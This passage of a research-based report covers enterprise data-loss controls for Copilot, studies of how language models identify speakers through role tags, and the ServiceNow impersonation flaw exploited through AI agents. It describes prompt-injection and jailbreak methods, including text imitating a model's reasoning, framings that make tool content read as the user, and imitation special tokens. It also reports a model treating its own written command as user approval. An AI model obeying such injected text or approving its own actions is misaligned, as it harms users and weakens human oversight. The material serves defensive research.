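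Hoitingh concludes that these controls reduce an organisation's dependence on full labelling. The controls may still depend on earlier metadata. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) describes the equivalent control in Cowork as excluding items that Purview has already classified. Purview normally classifies a file when someone creates, opens or shares it. Microsoft acknowledges that if nobody has touched a file in years and Purview has never classified it, protection policies "have nothing to act on".

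The stored classification is also a metadata label in this report's sense, although software writes it and employees may never see it. It can go out of date when the definitions of sensitive data change. For example, if a company added its own customer-number format to the list of sensitive types, files that Purview had scanned earlier would have no record of a match. Microsoft plans a recurring refresh, also due in preview in January 2027, that will reclassify existing files when definitions change. It plans to include a first scan and two refreshes in its E5 licence.

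Microsoft is revising the definitions of its built-in sensitive types at the same time, starting with more than 100 of the most widely used. Hoitingh advises organisations to retest their policies, since more precise definitions could still cause unexpected blocks or gaps. (A later section covers testing automatic labelling before enforcing it.)

Content detection is unlikely to replace human labels. A card number has a recognisable format, but a memo proposing to close a factory may contain no number or phrase that Purview would match. Its author knows it is sensitive and can label it in seconds. Administrators can use both methods in one policy, though Microsoft requires a separate rule for each.

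### A label ignored and a label never applied

Copilot may summarise a confidential document because its software fails to act on a correct label, as in the February fault, or because the document is in an unlabelled library, where the software works correctly but has no label to act on. These problems need very different remedies.

An illustrative calculation shows why. Suppose a company has 1,000 sensitive items. Let *c* be the fraction with a correct label and *r* the fraction of labelled items for which Copilot's software enforces the rule:

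share protected = *c* × *r*

If *c* is 0.8 and *r* is 0.95, the rule protects 760 items. Labelling every item would raise the total to 950, while perfect enforcement with the same labels would raise it only to 800, so this company should work on its labels first.

Now suppose a content check can identify a fraction *e* of the unlabelled items, and that the same software enforces its verdict:

share protected = *r* × (*c* + (1 − *c*)*e*)

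With *e* at 0.5, the number of protected items rises from 760 to 855. But if a code error makes the software skip all DLP rules for a folder, *r* is zero there, and neither better labels nor a better content check will help. Microsoft has not said whether its new content rules will run at the same point in the software as the label rule. If they do, a fault like February's would disable both. Encryption that withholds the right to extract text would be a more independent safeguard, because it doesn't rely on Copilot's software to check a rule.

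Customers also find each problem differently. A company can find gaps in its labelling by counting its unlabelled files. Neither that count nor a review of the rule's settings would have revealed the February fault, because the labels and settings were both in order. To find it, someone had to ask Copilot about a labelled message in Sent Items or Drafts, since a test that used only the inbox would have passed. Customers who found the fault could not repair it themselves. Harry Mylonas, a cloud governance architect at AWS, told The Stack that "your security is only as strong as the provider's latest code push".

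## Role tags: how language models tell who is speaking

A role tag is a metadata label that marks whether a passage in a language model's input comes from the system, the user, the model or a tool. In Bedrock and Copilot, ordinary software reads the label and acts on it, but the language model has to read role tags itself. Developers rely on these tags so that the model gives a sentence on a web page less authority than a request from the user. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that several models identify the speaker mainly from how a passage sounds, even when its tag is correct.

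### One stream of tokens

A chat window shows separate turns, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text it processes. The sequence contains the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any web pages the model has fetched, and the model's earlier answers and reasoning. The software that runs the model inserts a role tag before each turn, following formatting rules called a chat template.

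In a plain-language account of their paper, Ye and colleagues describe how these tags developed. In 2020, GPT-3 users typed speakers' names into their prompts because the model might otherwise respond to a question with another question. When ChatGPT came out in 2022, software began to add the tags. Developers later introduced a tool role for outside material and a reasoning role for the working that some models write before they answer.

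Modern templates mark the start and end of each turn with special tokens, which only the software can produce. If a user types the same characters, the software converts them into several ordinary tokens. This protects the boundary against forgery, much as the random suffix does in Bedrock. A model could therefore identify every speaker by finding the most recent special token and reading the role name after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network with only two layers could do this.

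Ordinary training doesn't force a model to learn to use role tags to tell who is speaking. In most conversations users write like users and tools return data, so a model that goes by style gets the speaker right almost every time. Going by style and going by tags give different answers only when someone writes in a style that doesn't match the tag, as an attacker does.

### How training gives a role its authority

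A role tag has no effect until a model learns to treat text differently because of it. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking that determines which instruction prevails when two conflict. System messages ranked first, then user messages, then tool results. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on synthetic conversations containing such conflicts. OpenAI has since added a developer role between system and user.

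Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a later OpenAI paper, define the ranking as a procedure. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses. Take the roles in order from the highest, and let *Cᵢ* be the set of responses that role *i*'s instructions allow:

*Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ*₋₁ ∩ *Cᵢ*, if any response is in both sets; otherwise *Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ*₋₁

For example, if the developer asks for answers in French and the user asks for one sentence, the model should write one French sentence. If a web page then contains an instruction to answer in English, no response can follow all three instructions, so the model ignores the one on the web page.

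Taken literally, this procedure lets a model follow a request in a web page as long as the request doesn't conflict with other instructions. Many prompt injections meet that condition, since a user who asks for a summary of a page has rarely forbidden the model to send an email. Developers therefore also train models to treat tool results as information, not as instructions. This rule depends even more on the model correctly identifying which text came from a tool.

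*When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that ordinary training data also strengthens the ranking, because models learn from conversations in which system prompt instructions are almost always obeyed. An earlier stage can therefore do harm by putting an outsider's text under a privileged tag, because the model has learned to give text under that tag more influence. Ye and colleagues studied the opposite failure, in which the tag is right but the model gives it too little weight.

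### Building a role probe

Ye and colleagues used linear probes to measure which role a model assigns to a passage. A linear probe is a simple classifier whose input is a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes for each token at each layer. A probe trained on real conversations would be hard to interpret because text under the reasoning tag also sounds like reasoning, so the probe might learn to detect either the tag or the style.

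Ye and colleagues therefore kept the text the same and varied only the tag. For each model, they placed each of 250 passages of neutral web text under five different tags: system, user, reasoning, assistant (the model's answer to the user) and tool. They ran the model on the resulting roughly 1,250 tagged passages and recorded the hidden states of the text, excluding the tag tokens. In some models the reasoning comes inside the assistant's turn, which pushes the answer further along the sequence, so they added random filler to even out the positions.

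They then fitted a logistic regression at each layer. It converts a token's hidden state *h* into a probability for each role *r*:

P(*r* | *h*) = exp(*wᵣ* · *h* + *bᵣ*) / Σₖ exp(*wₖ* · *h* + *bₖ*)

Training sets the weights *w* and *b*, and the sum runs over all the roles. Because the words are identical under every tag, the regression can separate the roles only by the tag's effect on the hidden states.

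Finally, they applied the probe to real conversations, which they had not used to train it. They accepted a probe only if it also identified the roles in correctly tagged conversations. A passage's reasoning score is the average probability that the probe assigns to the reasoning role across the passage. User and tool scores are calculated the same way.

### Style against tags

The first test used a short conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI (anyone can inspect its internal numbers). With the correct tags, the average reasoning score was 85 per cent for the model's reasoning, 3 per cent for the user's text and 5 per cent for the model's answers. When Ye and colleagues removed every tag, the reasoning still scored 83 per cent. When they put the entire conversation under user tags, the reasoning scored 85 per cent, and its user score was only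 2 per cent.

A probe that had learned only the effect of tags responded to the style of reasoning just as strongly when the tag was missing or wrong as when it was correct. In this model, the style and the tag evidently change the hidden states in much the same way.

One conversation is weak evidence, so Ye and colleagues repeated the test with 200 conversations on four open-weight models. This time they put everything under tool tags, as if a tool had returned it, and scored the parts users wrote. If the models relied on the tags to identify the speaker, the user score would fall to about zero and the tool score would rise to about 100 per cent.

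| Model | User score, user tags | Tool score, user tags | User score, tool tags | Tool score, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 0.0% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 3.8% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 5.3% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 4.1% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tags have some effect, since the tool score rises in every model. But the score stays below 20 per cent, and the style has a much larger effect.

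For the system role, position mattered more than style. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start of the input had a system score close to 100 per cent, and the score fell steadily for text placed later. When Ye and colleagues moved a correctly tagged system prompt to the hundredth token, its system score was about 5 per cent. This may help explain why models often fail to prioritise system prompts over users' requests.

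All four models have between 20 and 120 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't run these probes on closed models such as GPT-5 because they have no access to the hidden states. The tomato conversation used gpt-oss-20b, which separates the user, assistant and reasoning roles especially well, according to Ye and colleagues. They note that fewer models clearly separate the reasoning role than the user and assistant roles.

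### From scores to successful attacks

Ye and colleagues also devised an attack in which an outsider's text imitates the style of the model's own reasoning. They tried it on six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests from a standard test. It succeeded about 60 per cent of the time on average, whereas the plain requests and older attacks succeeded at most 4 per cent of the time. The attack succeeded less often on the three GPT-5 models than on the others, at rates between 17 and 52 per cent.

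Persuasive arguments in the imitations are unlikely to explain much of the effect. Absurd arguments worked about as well as plausible ones. Ye and colleagues also had another model reword each imitation to keep its argument but remove the typical phrasing of reasoning, and the success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent. In gpt-oss-20b, rewording lowered the average reasoning score of the inserted text from 79 to 29 per cent. The model's genuine reasoning averaged 68 per cent, lower than the original imitations.

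Ye and colleagues tested ordinary prompt injection separately, with gpt-oss-20b working as an agent. The user asked it to summarise a web page that contained a command to send a private file to an outside server. The researchers kept the command the same but placed it in 212 different framings, many of which made a claim about who was speaking. They then compared the command's user score with the outcome across 1,000 trials. The attack succeeded in 2 per cent of trials in the group with the lowest scores and 70 per cent in the group with the highest.

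The user score still predicted an attack's success when Ye and colleagues fitted a regression that controlled for the role each framing claimed. They included this control because the high-scoring framings might have been the ones that claimed to come from the user. A 10-percentage-point rise in the score multiplied the odds of a successful attack by about 1.8 (coefficient 6.01).

### Whether role confusion causes the attacks

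These results fit two explanations. The model may act on the role that the probe measures, or the wording may influence the model in some other way and change the probe's score as a side effect. The rewording test shows that wording affects success, but it doesn't show which explanation is right, because rewording changes other features of the text along with the score.

In *Role confusion*, a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Mogford tried to settle the question by testing gpt-oss-20b on 16 harmful requests. Without changing the text, Mogford pushed the model's hidden states along the direction that the probe associates with reasoning. Attack success barely changed. But it also barely changed when Mogford pushed along a direction chosen to separate successful attacks from refused ones, so the method was too weak to settle the question.

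A stronger intervention replaced the hidden states of the imitation with those of its reworded version, and success fell from 75 to 25 per cent. A random change of the same size had the same effect, so this test didn't show that role caused the drop either. Mogford did find two signs that the probe's score might be a side effect. About 95 per cent of the difference between the original and reworded hidden states lay outside the directions the probe uses, and the score did not predict success among texts in the same style.

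One of the paper's authors replied that the probe's direction measures role confusion but doesn't necessarily cause it. The author based the causal claim on the agent trials, which varied only the framing of a fixed command, and conceded that the rewording test was harder to interpret. The author also argued that any hidden third factor that fit the results would amount to perceived role under another name. This seems slightly too strong, because framing could also make a command stand out from a long article, which might make the model more likely to follow it regardless of the role it perceived.

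*Steering role confusion*, a post from August 2026, describes a more direct test, again on gpt-oss-20b. The experimenters recorded the model's hidden states for one command, both when it was framed as coming from the user and when it was framed as coming from a tool. They added the average difference between the two to the hidden states while the model processed a web page containing the command. Attack success rose from almost zero to nearly 80 per cent as they increased the strength of this change. Subtracting the difference instead reduced attack success to almost zero. They ran 50 trials at each strength.

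This is good evidence that the internal difference between "from the user" and "from a tool" affects obedience, at least in one model. The added difference may include more than role, since it contains anything else that differed between the two framings. The experiment didn't cover imitated reasoning, so the causal question is still open there.

The same association appears in other models. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted the role probe to Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 and measured how system-like the injected text appeared. They report how well this measure separates attacks from harmless text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For successful attacks it reached 0.82 on Qwen3.6 and 0.80 on Gemma 4, and for unsuccessful ones 0.63 and 0.76. A measure of how far the model's attention moves away from the trusted instruction reached 0.95 and 0.89 for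 successful attacks. Role confusion is therefore probably only part of what happens inside a model during an attack.

### Imitating the structure of a conversation

Edelman and colleagues argue that models don't rely on style alone to tell who is speaking. They gave models a conversation and asked whether a short extract had come from a tool. In one version, a message contained text in the style of a different speaker. In the other, the text was random web material with no distinctive style, but ordinary characters around it imitated the special tokens. Style almost never misled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but the imitation tokens did. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes over style.

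Edelman and colleagues used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where agents handle tasks such as email, to test attacks that combine both cues. Some models refuse harmful tasks whoever asks, so a low attack success rate alone wouldn't show that a model had identified the speaker correctly. The researchers therefore also had the real user request each task and compared the two rates.

| Model | Ratio of the two rates | Did the task for a tool result | Did the task for the user |
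|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 22.0% | 34.8% |

A ratio near 100 per cent means that the false user had about as much authority as the real one. The test favoured the attacker because the tools passed on every character unchanged, whereas a real product might remove or escape the imitation tokens first. The models also have successors that Edelman and colleagues didn't test, such as the one described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026).

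Some models also neglect roles when nobody is attacking them. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models harmless instructions that contradicted each other, such as different places to save a file, and scored almost 1.9 million replies. They could send the same sentence as a real system message or as a user message with a written label. In every Qwen model, an instruction at the start of the system message lost most of its conflicts with later instructions. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models usually followed that instruction when it came from the developer.

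For tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, all 14 models followed the policy less often when it was a real system message than when it was labelled user text in the same position. The gap ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. A developer who moves a rule into the system prompt to strengthen it may therefore weaken it. In two-way conflicts, at most 3 per cent of replies mentioned the conflict or hedged.

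The wording of a label can matter more than its official role. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the same passage in the system role and changed only the name of an inner tag. Models explicitly flagged an error in 30 per cent of cases when the name was meaningless, and in 70 per cent when it was "memory". So models respond to tags partly according to what the words in them mean, and an outsider can write those words too.

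### Training against false cues

Guo and colleagues give the most detailed public account of newer hierarchy training. Each of their exercises contains a high-priority instruction, such as a word the model must never use, and a short program that checks whether the response obeyed it. A second model writes the conflicting low-priority message. It tests drafts on the model in training and revises them, so the attacks get harder as that model improves. Some exercises contain requests that only look forbidden, so the model can't earn rewards by refusing everything.

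Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini this way, and its average score on 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. They also hired 127 people to attack the models and paid bounties for success. The attackers succeeded on 36.2 per cent of tasks against the original model and 11.7 per cent against the trained model, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model (an average of 52, compared with 33). When another copy of the trained model checked the answers, the attackers succeeded on 7.1 per cent of tasks.

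The training lowered GPT-5-Mini's win rate against an older model, o1, from 71 to 66 per cent in blind comparisons of ordinary chat answers. The security gains depend on the attacker. The trained model resisted every attack in OpenAI's fixed internal test of prompt injection, but when Guo and colleagues trained a new attacker specifically against it, the attacker's success rate started low and climbed steadily.

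A model can resist an attack because it recognises that the text came from a tool, or because the text resembles attacks from its training. Ye and colleagues argue that current defences mostly rely on this resemblance, which would explain why models with near-perfect test scores still fail against people who keep rewording their attacks. The OpenAI results don't settle this because they measure the model's behaviour, not how it identified the speaker. But the model also improved against attacks left out of its training, which suggests that it learned more than a list of known phrases.

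Edelman and colleagues found that protection against one false cue may not extend to another. They trained a tiny model on artificial conversations until it resisted misleading style, but it became vulnerable to imitation structure, which it had previously resisted. They then trained two copies of a full-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B, one to resist each cue. Both copies handled new examples of the cue they were trained to resist. The copy trained against imitation structure did not improve on misleading style. The copy trained against misleading style reached at most 36 per cent accuracy on a few kinds of imitation structure, and did not improve when the imitation used Qwen's own format. A developer can train a model to resist both cues, but it might then rely on a third that nobody has thought to test.

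Some researchers want finer ranks than the four roles allow. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes attaching a privilege value to each instruction, so that a single message can contain text of several ranks. The values are written into the prompt, so an application would have to stop outsiders from adding their own values. The model also has to obey the values, and when Laddha and colleagues tested numbered priorities, no model respected even two levels in at least 95 per cent of its replies.

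### Building the role into the model

A tag appears once, at the start of a turn, and a fetched web page may run for thousands of tokens after it. Role embeddings repeat the information at every token. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the model, and this method adds a second list that stands for the role:

input for token *t* = embedding of the token + embedding of its role

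The application sets the role embedding, so text on a web page can't change it. Related designs leave gaps in the position numbers between messages, or feed each role to the model as a separate stream. According to Edelman and colleagues, the papers proposing these designs report better resistance to prompt injection, but none tested imitation special tokens.

These designs make the label impossible to forge and harder to lose, but the model still has to learn to rely on it rather than on writing style. If style predicts the speaker equally well in training, training does little to teach this. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested role embeddings as part of a five-level instruction hierarchy and found that they mainly changed how readily the model refused, and affected how accurately it resolved conflicts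 less.

### Where the defences stand

Laboratories report low attack success rates for their recent models. In August 2026 OpenAI updated the system card for its GPT-5.6 models with results from GPT-Red, a model it trained to find attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that direct attacks by a user succeeded against the Sol version about 0.05 per cent of the time. Attacks hidden in material from tools succeeded at average rates of 3.77 per cent for Sol, 3.32 for Terra and 2.94 for Luna. These attacks, which test whether a model can tell a tool from a user, succeeded about 75 times as often against Sol as direct ones.

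A rate of 3.77 per cent is low for one attempt, but an attacker can often make many. If the attempts were independent, 18 would give about an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not fully independent, and OpenAI's figures come from its test environments, so they don't measure the likelihood of a breach in a working product.

These figures are compatible with the ratios near 100 per cent in AgentDojo, although they look very different. OpenAI counted how often attacks succeeded, and its models may have stopped many of them because the requests looked harmful. Edelman and colleagues adjusted for such refusals to measure whether a model could tell the false user from the real one. They also tested older OpenAI models and allowed imitation tokens through. A model can have a low attack success rate and still confuse the speakers when a request looks harmless, such as one to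 move a meeting or forward an invoice.

Ye and colleagues say that the leading closed models now mostly resist imitated reasoning. They think these models have learned to discount reasoning that doesn't sound like their own, but still misidentify its source. They consider this a problem in itself, because a model that discounts its own reasoning may act on something other than what it wrote, and people who monitor the model by reading its reasoning would learn less. This is an interpretation of how closed models behave, and only the laboratories could check it with probes.

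Role confusion can also arise without an attacker. Ye and colleagues describe a known pattern in which Claude writes something in its own turn that sounds like a user's command, and later treats it as a real instruction. In an agent that needs permission to delete files or spend money, the model could in effect supply its own approval. The application doesn't share this confusion, because it received each message through a known channel and has a record of who sent it. A tool runner that looks for the employee's approval in that record, and not in the model's account of the conversation, won't accept an approval that the model wrote itself. (A later section covers systems that enforce such labels outside the model.)

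## ServiceNow: an email address accepted as proof of identity

An application's record of who sent a message is reliable only if the sender's identity was properly checked. ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use for support requests, staff records and other internal work. In October 2025 the security company AppOmni found that one of ServiceNow's chat interfaces matched callers to accounts by email address alone. The interface also required a secret, but it was the same for every customer. An outsider who had the secret could impersonate any employee whose email address they knew, and ServiceNow's AI agents would then act with that employee's rights. ServiceNow fixed the flaw within days and published the details in January 2026 as CVE-2025-12420, its number in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws.

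The fault involves two metadata labels. User identity records the person the system treats as its user, and user role records a set of powers that person has, such as "administrator". ServiceNow looks up roles from the identity, so anyone it accepts under another user's identity also gets that user's roles.

### Identifier, authentication and authorization

The US standards institute NIST defines the relevant terms in its *Glossary*. An identifier is a piece of data that belongs to exactly one person or thing in a given context. Authentication is proving control of something tied to an account, such as a password or a security key. Authorization is deciding whether to grant access, usually by evaluating attributes such as roles. At a cash machine, the card number is the identifier, entering the PIN is authentication, and applying the daily limit is authorization.

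An email address can identify an account, but employees print their addresses on business cards, so knowing one doesn't prove who is writing. An email address is also a weak identifier by NIST's definition, because a company may reassign a former employee's address.

The table applies these terms to the faulty interface, as described in AppOmni's *Agentic AI security vulnerability*.

| Question | What the interface relied on | Was that enough? |
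|---|---|---|
| Which account does the caller mean? | Email address | Usually |
| Is the connecting program genuine? | A secret common to all customers | No |
| Does the account belong to this caller? | The same email address | No |
| What may the account's owner do? | The account's roles | Yes, if the caller is the owner |

The interface had an identifier and it had authorization. It lacked authentication of the person.

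### A secret that every customer shared

Many organisations connect Virtual Agent, ServiceNow's chatbot, to Slack or Microsoft Teams so that employees can report a broken laptop without opening ServiceNow. The connecting program identifies itself with a secret, which works as its password. ServiceNow must then identify the employee who is writing, and it can do this by automatically comparing email addresses. ServiceNow's *Account linking in pre-built messaging integrations*, updated in March 2026, describes a user whose addresses match as "linked (authenticated)".

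This can be a reasonable design. If an employee has logged in to a workplace chat service that the employer manages, the service can identify who is writing and report their email address. The secret shows that the address came from a program that ServiceNow has reason to trust.

The fault was in a set of connections ServiceNow added for outside AI agents. According to AppOmni, these connections used the same unchanging secret in every customer's installation. Anyone who obtained it could pose as a connecting program to any customer with the connections active, then supply any email address. The secret gave its holder no special rights unless the email address matched an account.

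Sharing a secret also makes it much more likely to leak. Suppose each of 1,000 customers has an independent 0.1 per cent chance per year of leaking its secret. Each customer faces only that risk if the secrets are separate, but if all of them share one secret, the chance that at least one customer leaks it within a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, and the leak exposes all 1,000.

A separate secret for each customer would have reduced this risk, but it would not have proved who the caller was. When a login passes from one organisation to another through an intermediary, NIST's *Common Federation Requirements* treats the final connection as only as strong as the weakest one on the path. In ServiceNow's faulty connections, no stage had to authenticate the person, so even a strong secret would have protected an unproven claim of identity.

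### Microsoft's warning in 2023

In June 2023, Microsoft had already publicly warned developers, in *Potential Risk of Privilege Escalation in Azure AD Applications*, never to use the email address in a login token for authorization. A login token is a statement about a user that a login service passes to an application. Microsoft's *Migrate away from using email claims for user identification or authorization* explains that a user without a mailbox could have any address in their profile. Such a user could log in at their own organisation and then reach another person's account in an application that identified users by email address.

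Microsoft now removes unverified addresses from the tokens of new applications that serve several organisations. It tells developers to identify each user by two unique codes, one for the organisation and one for the person. But Woodruff, an identity specialist at the security company Semperis, describes later research that still found nine vulnerable applications in Microsoft's application gallery.

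In Microsoft's case, the attacker logged in, though as somebody else, and the application misread the result. ServiceNow's interface did not require the person to log in. A permanent code would therefore have been a better identifier than the email address, but it still would not have proved who was calling.

### Why later controls did not help

Multifactor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, and single sign-on lets an employee use one login for many applications. Both run when a person logs in. The chat interface linked the caller to an account without either, so an employer could require a security key for every ordinary login and still have no protection on this route.

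The role checks ran, but they used the impersonated employee's roles. According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*, updated the month before AppOmni's report, an agent by default runs with the identity and roles of whoever invokes it. Unlike the compiler in Hardy's story of the confused deputy, ServiceNow's agents did take the user's identity into account, but an earlier stage had misidentified the user.

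ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio*, updated in May 2026, sets out as many as six checks in a row. The workflow, the agent and the tool can each have an access list, which determines who may use it, and a role mask, which is a list of the roles it may run with. Let *R*(*u*) be the roles of user *u*, and let *M*₁, *M*₂ and *M*₃ be the masks of the workflow, agent and tool:

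roles available to the tool = *R*(*u*) ∩ *M*₁ ∩ *M*₂ ∩ *M*₃

The calculation takes in the user's identity once, at the start. If an impostor is accepted as *u*, an administrator, every access list correctly identifies the administrator's permissions but grants them to the impostor. More checks of the same kind would repeat the error. The masks don't depend on the caller's identity because an administrator sets them in advance. If *M*₂ contains only the role for editing support tickets, someone posing as an administrator can edit tickets through that agent but cannot use the administrator's other roles.

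ServiceNow also offers a supervised mode, in which a person must approve a tool's action before it runs. This stops an impostor only if the request for approval reaches the real employee or another member of staff. If the request goes back into the same conversation, the impostor can approve it. (The next section covers forged approvals.)

The false identity also makes an investigation harder. Aaron Costello, the AppOmni researcher who found the fault, says in TechInformed's *The BodySnatcher breach that wasn't* that conversation logs do not show whether the user who started a conversation was impersonated. He advises investigators to compare the network address in a separate transaction log with the one the administrator normally uses. The logged address can serve as a check because it doesn't come from the email match.

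### What the agents added

AppOmni considered the risk from the shared secret and the email match alone "relatively minimal". In organisations that let the chatbot hand conversations to a person, an outsider could have messaged support staff in a colleague's name, but would not have seen the replies because the system sent them to an address set in advance.

AI agents made the false identity far more useful to an attacker. ServiceNow supplied a sample agent that could create records in any part of a customer's system. In AppOmni's demonstration, an outsider used that agent under an administrator's identity to obtain a new administrator account. AppOmni found that an agent could run this way even if the customer had not connected it to a chat channel, as long as the agent was active and the impersonated user had the necessary permissions.

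### The official record

According to ServiceNow's description in the CVE record published by MITRE (2026), the fault could let an unauthenticated user impersonate another user and "perform the operations that the impersonated user is entitled to ...". The fault affected two components.

| Component | Affected versions | Repaired versions |
|---|---|---|
| Now Assist AI Agents | Up to 5.1.17, and 5.2.0 to 5.2.18 | 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 |
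| Virtual Agent API | Up to 3.15.1, and 4.0.0 to 4.0.3 | 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 |

The earliest affected version of Now Assist AI Agents is 5.0.26 according to the record and 5.0.24 according to AppOmni.

AppOmni reported the fault on 23 October 2025. On 30 October ServiceNow updated "the majority of hosted instances", the installations it runs for customers, according to its advisory as quoted in TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*. It also gave updates to customers who run the software themselves, and AppOmni says ServiceNow emailed customers about the fault that day. The public record appeared on 12 January 2026, so customers who ran their own installations had 74 days after the repair to update before the details became widely known.

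ServiceNow rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, or "critical". The US National Vulnerability Database lists this score in *CVE-2025-12420 Detail* but has no assessment of its own.

In the CVE record, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's entry of 14 January 2026 reads "Exploitation: none". CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that ServiceNow also said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the fault before the repair. These statements are reassuring but not conclusive, given what Costello says about the conversation logs. An impostor who only read records would probably have been harder to notice than one who created a new administrator account.

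ServiceNow classified the weakness as CWE-250, "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges". That category fits the powerful sample agent, which made the consequences worse, but not the acceptance of an email address as proof of identity. CWE-807, which covers security decisions that rely on untrusted inputs, seems a better fit for that part of the fault.

### AppOmni's assessment

AppOmni named the fault "BodySnatcher" and made stronger claims about it than the vendor did. Knowles (2026) reports in *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents* that Costello called it "the most severe AI-driven vulnerability uncovered to date". Costello also said that nearly half of AppOmni's Fortune 100 customers used the affected applications, and told TechInformed that all ServiceNow customers were at risk because they all received the sample agent by default. The CVE record, however, covers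 only certain versions of the two components.

AppOmni demonstrated that an outsider could gain administrator access, which supports a critical rating. It does not back up the claim that this was the worst AI vulnerability by comparing it with others, and it sells a product that protects ServiceNow's agents. TechInformed recommends the official wording as the safest basis for organisations to assess their own exposure.

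### The repairs and what each one covers

ServiceNow's immediate response was to replace the shared credentials and remove the powerful sample agent. AppOmni says these changes stopped the attack it had demonstrated, and that customers on ServiceNow's own servers didn't need to do anything more. But it warns that customers may have made the same design choices in connections and agents they built themselves. Its longer-term advice, some of it reported in ThaiCERT's *Critical AI-Driven Vulnerability Discovered in ServiceNow Could Lead to Full System Compromise* (2026), covers four kinds of control.

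| Control | What it covers | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger proof when linking accounts | Impersonation by someone with the secret and an email address | Harmful requests from the real account owner |
| Approval before deploying an agent | New agents with more power than their task needs | False identities |
| Narrower agent rights | Damage done through an agent under a false identity | Misuse of the rights the agent keeps |
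| Removal of unused agents | Powers that nobody needs but an impostor could use | Agents still in use |

To authenticate users, the system must require stronger proof of identity than an email address when it links accounts. AppOmni recommends multifactor authentication at this step, preferably with an authenticator app rather than text messages, because criminals can take over a phone number. This would protect an account even if someone stole the connection's secret. An administrator must select the option in the settings, and the script that links the accounts must also contain the code to carry out the check. Without that code, the configuration could show "multifactor" even though callers are never asked for a second factor.

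Manual linking is another way to get stronger proof. In Microsoft Teams, ServiceNow can send the employee to its own login page and ask them to confirm the link. This takes a little longer, but the employer's usual login rules can then apply.

ServiceNow has a setting that requires a designated "AI steward" to review and approve each agent before release. The steward can ask whether an agent that answers holiday questions needs to create user accounts. This review would be useful even without impostors, since an agent with excessive rights can also misuse them by mistake.

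Role masks are the main way to narrow an agent's rights. ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent* requires them for agents that run as the invoking user, but administrators with enough access can override the requirement and allow all roles. Masks do not apply to agents that run under their own fixed account. According to ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents*, updated in September 2026, such an agent has every role assigned to that account, which may include roles the caller lacks. An impostor who passes the agent's access list could then use permissions that the impersonated employee doesn't have, so these accounts need few roles and their agents need a short list of permitted callers.

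ServiceNow's administration tools flag agents that nobody has used for more than 90 days. AppOmni advises reviewing these agents and deactivating or deleting those that serve no purpose. Disconnecting an agent from its chat channel is not enough, because in AppOmni's tests an active agent could run without a channel.

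## LangChain, AWS, Google and Vercel: records trusted because of their format

ServiceNow's chat interface accepted an email address as proof of who was writing. Between December 2025 and August 2026, similar faults became public in agent software from LangChain, AWS, Google and Vercel. In each case, a program treated the format of a record or request as proof of where it came from.

Agent software keeps much of its information in structured records, such as a model's request to use a tool, a person's approval or a saved message. Each kind of record has a fixed format so that later stages can recognise it. The marker that gives a record's type is a metadata label. The label can identify a record as a tool request, but it doesn't show that the model wrote the request. Anyone who knows the format and can get data into the right place can produce a record that looks the same.

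### LangChain: a reserved key in ordinary data

LangChain is an open-source framework for building applications and agents on language models. Cyata (2025), the security company that found the fault, put LangChain's downloads at about 98 million in one month.

LangChain converts objects in a program's memory to text so that they can be stored or passed to another program, and later rebuilds them from that text. Some are LangChain's own objects, such as messages and prompt templates. The rest are plain dictionaries, sets of named values with no special meaning to LangChain. LangChain puts a reserved key, "lc", in the saved form of its own objects so that it can tell the two apart when it reloads them.

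A plain dictionary can contain any key, including the reserved one. The saving function therefore has to escape any dictionary that contains the reserved key, which means altering it in a way that the reloading function can recognise and undo. Similarly, when a spreadsheet program saves a table as comma-separated text, it puts quotation marks around any cell that contains a comma, so that the comma doesn't start a new column.

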